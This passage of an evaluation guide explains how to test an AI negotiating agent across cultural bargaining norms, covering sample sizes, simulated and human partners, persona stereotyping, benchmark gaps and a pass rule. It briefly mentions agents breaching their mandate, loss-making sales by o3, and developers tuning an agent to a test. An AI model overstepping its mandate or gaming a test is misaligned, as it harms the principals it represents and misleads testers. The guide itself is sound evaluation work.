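### Work out how many runs are enough

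Suppose 80% of matched pairs reach a deal, and the tester wants to notice if mixed pairs manage only 70%. The usual formula gives the number of independent runs for each condition:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Detecting a fall half as large, five points, would require a sample roughly four times as big.

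But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, because some scenarios are easy for everyone. In the English–Korean study, one electronics listing ended in a deal in all 36 negotiations, while one bike sold in only 5 of 18 English attempts. If a tester runs each scenario 18 times and the results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the number of runs has to grow by a factor of

1 + (18 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.4

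That makes about 1,280 runs per condition, or 71 scenarios of 18 runs each. Eighteen runs of one scenario give about as much information as four independent runs, and more repeats could never raise that above five. Money is therefore better spent on new scenarios than on more repeats.

Matching reduces the number further. If matched and mixed pairs bargain over the same scenarios, the tester can subtract one agreement rate from the other within each scenario, and most of the difference between easy and hard scenarios cancels out. What remains is how much the change varies from scenario to scenario. In Eom and Khandwekar's results, the gap between Korean and English ranged from 0 to 61 points across the 12 scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 17.6. With that spread, detecting a ten-point change takes

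(1.96 + 0.84)² × 17.6² ÷ 10² ≈ 24

scenarios, or about 25 to be safe. At 18 runs each, that is 450 runs per condition instead of 1,280.

This saving isn't guaranteed, because an estimate of the spread from 12 scenarios is rough. The true spread could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 30 points, so the test could need between 12 and 70 scenarios. The effect of changing norms may also vary more or less across scenarios than the effect of changing language. A small pilot with the actual agent would give a better estimate.

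A small test can easily miss rare failures. If an agent broke its mandate in 1% of negotiations, a tester who ran 30 would probably see no breach. Even in 300 independent negotiations, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. A clean record over 300 is therefore fair evidence that the rate is below 1%, but only against partners like those in the test. In Bergemann's study, loss-making sales happened only when o3 was the buyer, so a test with only other buyers would have missed them.

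### Who should play the partner

A scripted program is the cheapest partner and the easiest to understand. The tester writes the rules for A and B buyers, and so knows what each buyer's offers mean. But rigid rules can themselves cause negotiations to fail. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* explains that a program that raised its offers on a fixed schedule reached few deals because talks with patient sellers dragged on until they stalled, and impatient sellers left early. A tester might mistake such failures for a clash of norms.

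Researchers have also built partners from theories of culture. In *Cultural Differentiation of Negotiating Agents*, Gert Jan Hofstede, Jonker and Verwaart (2010) simulated traders who bargain over goods of hidden quality. The traders weigh market value, quality and risk, and their behaviour follows Geert Hofstede's model of national cultures. The assumptions in such a simulation are easier to inspect and change than those in a language model.

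But the evidence for those assumptions is uneven. Schoen (2020), in *Lacking pluralism*, reviewed research on negotiation across cultures and found that about 73% of the findings concerned individualism and at most three concerned masculinity, both of which are Hofstede dimensions. A trader built on Hofstede's whole model therefore relies on a good deal of guesswork about bargaining.

People from the groups concerned are the best judges of whether a refusal was rude or an offer was serious, but testing with them is slow and expensive. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, detecting a difference of half a point takes about 63 people in each group. Kersten shows that recruiting across countries is feasible. In that study, 166 people from Austria, Ecuador, Finland and Switzerland bargained anonymously through a website. The system can keep a negotiation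 going for weeks, which is closer to negotiating a real supply contract than a one-hour exercise is.

A sensible order is to test the agent first with scripted buyers for the main comparison, then with language models for more varied conversation, and finally with people as a check. The human partners should include several traders from each place, since one cooperative importer in Seoul can't represent other traders there.

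### How well models imitate cultural groups

A one-sentence prompt can tell a language model to play a Korean buyer. The nearest evidence on bargaining comes from González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. They had software search the web for descriptions of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane and Aché. GPT-3.5 then played games such as the ultimatum game as a typical member of each society, answering each task 100 times.

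The simulated societies differed significantly from one another. The Machiguenga and Tsimane agents were more selfish than the Aché agents, which fits the offers people in those societies made. But the researchers call the resemblance qualitative, and they recommend the method for piloting experiments, not for replacing people. The web pages and the model's training text may also have contained the published results of the original games. In addition, 100 answers from one profile shouldn't be treated as a sample of 100 people.

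*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, lists two checks in this study: a comparison with field data and a test for differences between the simulated groups. Only the comparison with field data can show that the differences are accurate, because a model could produce six clearly distinct groups and get all of them wrong.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured whether simulated countries differ from one another as much as real ones do. Four models answered questions on values or personality, with 300 simulated people per country. The researchers calculated how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, then divided this by the same figure for real respondents. A result of 100% means the simulated and real differences are the same size.

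| What the prompt described | Difference between countries, relative to real people |
|---|---|
| The country only | 184–501% |
| A short persona, adapted to the country and expanded | 44–99% |
| A detailed profile of background, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% |

A Korean buyer described in one sentence is therefore likely to be a caricature, while one described in detail may hardly differ from a Canadian buyer. The researchers drew the traits in the detailed profiles without regard to country, which may partly explain the similarity.

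Ordinary accuracy scores can miss the flattening of differences between countries. The detailed profiles usually came closest to each country's real answers, yet flattened the differences most. To see how that can happen, Chae and colleagues took real answers on values and moved every country a fifth of the way towards the average. This removed 38% of the difference between countries but added an error only 0.5% as large as a typical simulation's. Their own measure ignores the direction of differences, so the score might not change if two countries traded places.

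Personas meant to represent different countries can also differ in the wrong direction. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), personas for six nations, based on Hofstede's scores, differed in the expected direction in at most 75% of cases, while random guessing would be right half the time. National differences were barely visible with the larger of two Gemma models and strong with the smaller one, so changing the model could give a tester a partner with almost no national traits or one with exaggerated traits.

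Simulated people may also resemble each other too closely. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that when a model is asked to play someone from a given country, its answers only partly match that country's values and vary much less than real people's answers. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem even when the model was also given information about the individual's behavior. The problem may be worse for some groups, since in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied than others and used more of the words that mark a group as different.

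Most of these studies used surveys or self-descriptions. A model that fails a values survey might still haggle convincingly, but evidence from negotiation gives some reason to doubt it. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared models with people in a board game of alliances and betrayals. All the models fell short on reassurance and on sharing personal thoughts, both of which are needed to test politeness and relationships.

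### The risk of testing against a stereotype

A caricature and a flattened persona would mislead the tester in opposite ways. If a simulated Korean buyer never says no, the seller's agent might fail a test that it would pass with real buyers. If the developer then trained the agent to treat every reply as a veiled refusal, it would do worse with the actual buyer in Seoul, who may refuse plainly. With a flattened persona, the supposed B buyer bargains like an A buyer, so the agent passes, the measured loss from mixing is near zero, and nobody learns that the agent can't read hints.

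The tester can avoid much of this by giving the partner a convention instead of a nationality, such as "don't state your priorities, but make your offers reflect them". *CC-Mediation* (2026), a benchmark for settling cross-cultural conflicts, similarly varies single value dimensions instead of whole identities. The tester should also vary the strength of the convention, since a real buyer may hint about price but speak plainly about delivery.

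Before the test begins, testers need to check whether each partner's offers reveal its priorities and whether a B buyer behaves differently from an A buyer. Fluent speakers can look for stereotypes that the model added on its own. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), four people rated 210 personas that a model had adapted to Hong Kong, Germany or the United States, looking for traits that the original description didn't support.

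Agents can also be compared with transcripts of real negotiations. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) compares models with people on language, anger and strategy in the same dispute, and KODIS is one source of such dialogues. In *An Annotation Scheme for Cross-Cultural Argumentation and Persuasion Dialogues*, Georgila, Artstein and colleagues used annotated dialogues to teach software culture-specific ways of arguing. A simulated partner that learned from transcripts has a better basis than one based only on a country's name, though it may still copy the habits of the particular people who took part.

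### What PieArena and AgoraBench leave out

*PieArena* measures much of what this test needs. It reports the joint gain, which it calls the "total pie", and each side's share. Its contests between 13 models also swap the roles and balance who speaks first. It varies the models, the roles and some added planning software, but not the bargaining norms. A tester could keep its design but match up different norms instead of different models.

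GPT-5's human partners were students in negotiation courses at one American business school. In a property sale, GPT-5 took an average of 60% of the joint gain. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 54%, though the difference from an even split could be due to chance. An agent that does well against people who were taught the same methods might do worse against a trader who has never heard of them.

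AgoraBench, the benchmark introduced in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, covers nine market settings, including monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation. It scores the buyer on savings, bargaining power and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. The researchers weighted these measures to match the preferences of 180 people who compared negotiations, and the combined score predicted those preferences better than profit alone did. They acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't yet capture cultural norms.

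One part of the score would cause trouble if a tester used it across norms. AgoraBench measures a buyer's bargaining power as

(opening price − final price) ÷ (opening price − seller's cost)

A four-week order costs the seller $8.00 a cup and closes at $10.00. If she opened at $12.50, the buyer scores 0.56. If she opened at $16.00, because everyone in her trade starts high, the buyer scores 0.75. The buyer hasn't bargained any better, so this measure would make agents look stronger wherever high opening prices are customary.

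### Monitoring after release

A provider may change a model without telling the supplier. Five of the 13 models in *PieArena* had undated names, so their providers could update them without changing the names. The supplier should therefore rerun a fixed set of scenarios every month, not only after known updates. It should hide some of these scenarios from the developers, who might otherwise tune the agent to the test.

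Real negotiations are harder to score because the supplier can't calculate the joint gain without knowing what the cups are worth to the buyer. It can still count disputes over whether a deal exists, offers that the limit-checking software blocked, decisions that principals reversed, and buyers who ordered again. It could also ask a sample of buyers a few questions from the inventory to learn how they felt.

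A simple alarm can separate a real change from noise. If a marketplace handles 400 separate negotiations a month and 80% normally end in a deal, chance alone would rarely take the rate below 74%. If the rate falls to 71% one month, someone should read the transcripts, though the cause may be a new group of buyers with smaller budgets. The records, like the agent's own notes, should describe what buyers did and not where they come from.

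### A pass rule

The supplier should write down the pass rule before seeing any results. For the cup seller's agent, it might be:

| Check | The agent passes if |
|---|---|
| Mandate and false deals | It has no breaches and no false deals in 300 separate cases with each kind of buyer. |
| Loss from mixing norms | The upper end of the 95% interval is below 50 cents a cup. |
| Seller's own gain | The upper end of the 95% interval for her part of that loss is below 25 cents a cup. |
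| Stated culture | Changing only the buyer's country moves the average price by less than 10 cents. |
| Human partners | Buyers who meet a mismatched agent rate it no more than half a point lower than those who meet a matched one. |

The limits are a matter of judgement. The fifty-cent limit is a tenth of the most a pair could earn, and a seller with thinner margins might want a smaller one.

Using the upper end of the interval keeps an agent from passing a small test by luck. Suppose the loss from mixing has a standard deviation of 80 cents across scenarios. With ten scenarios, the interval extends about 57 cents either side of the estimate, so the agent would fail even if its estimated loss were zero. It would have passed under a rule that required only "no significant difference". With 50 scenarios, the margin is about 23 cents. The agent that lost 65 cents then has an interval from 42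 to 88 cents and fails. If the developer teaches it to compare the buyer's offers and the loss falls to 20 cents on new scenarios, the upper end is 43 cents and it passes this check.

An agent that fails with only one kind of buyer may still be useful. The supplier could release it if the seller agrees to read the whole conversation, not just the final terms, before approving a deal with anyone who answers questions with offers.
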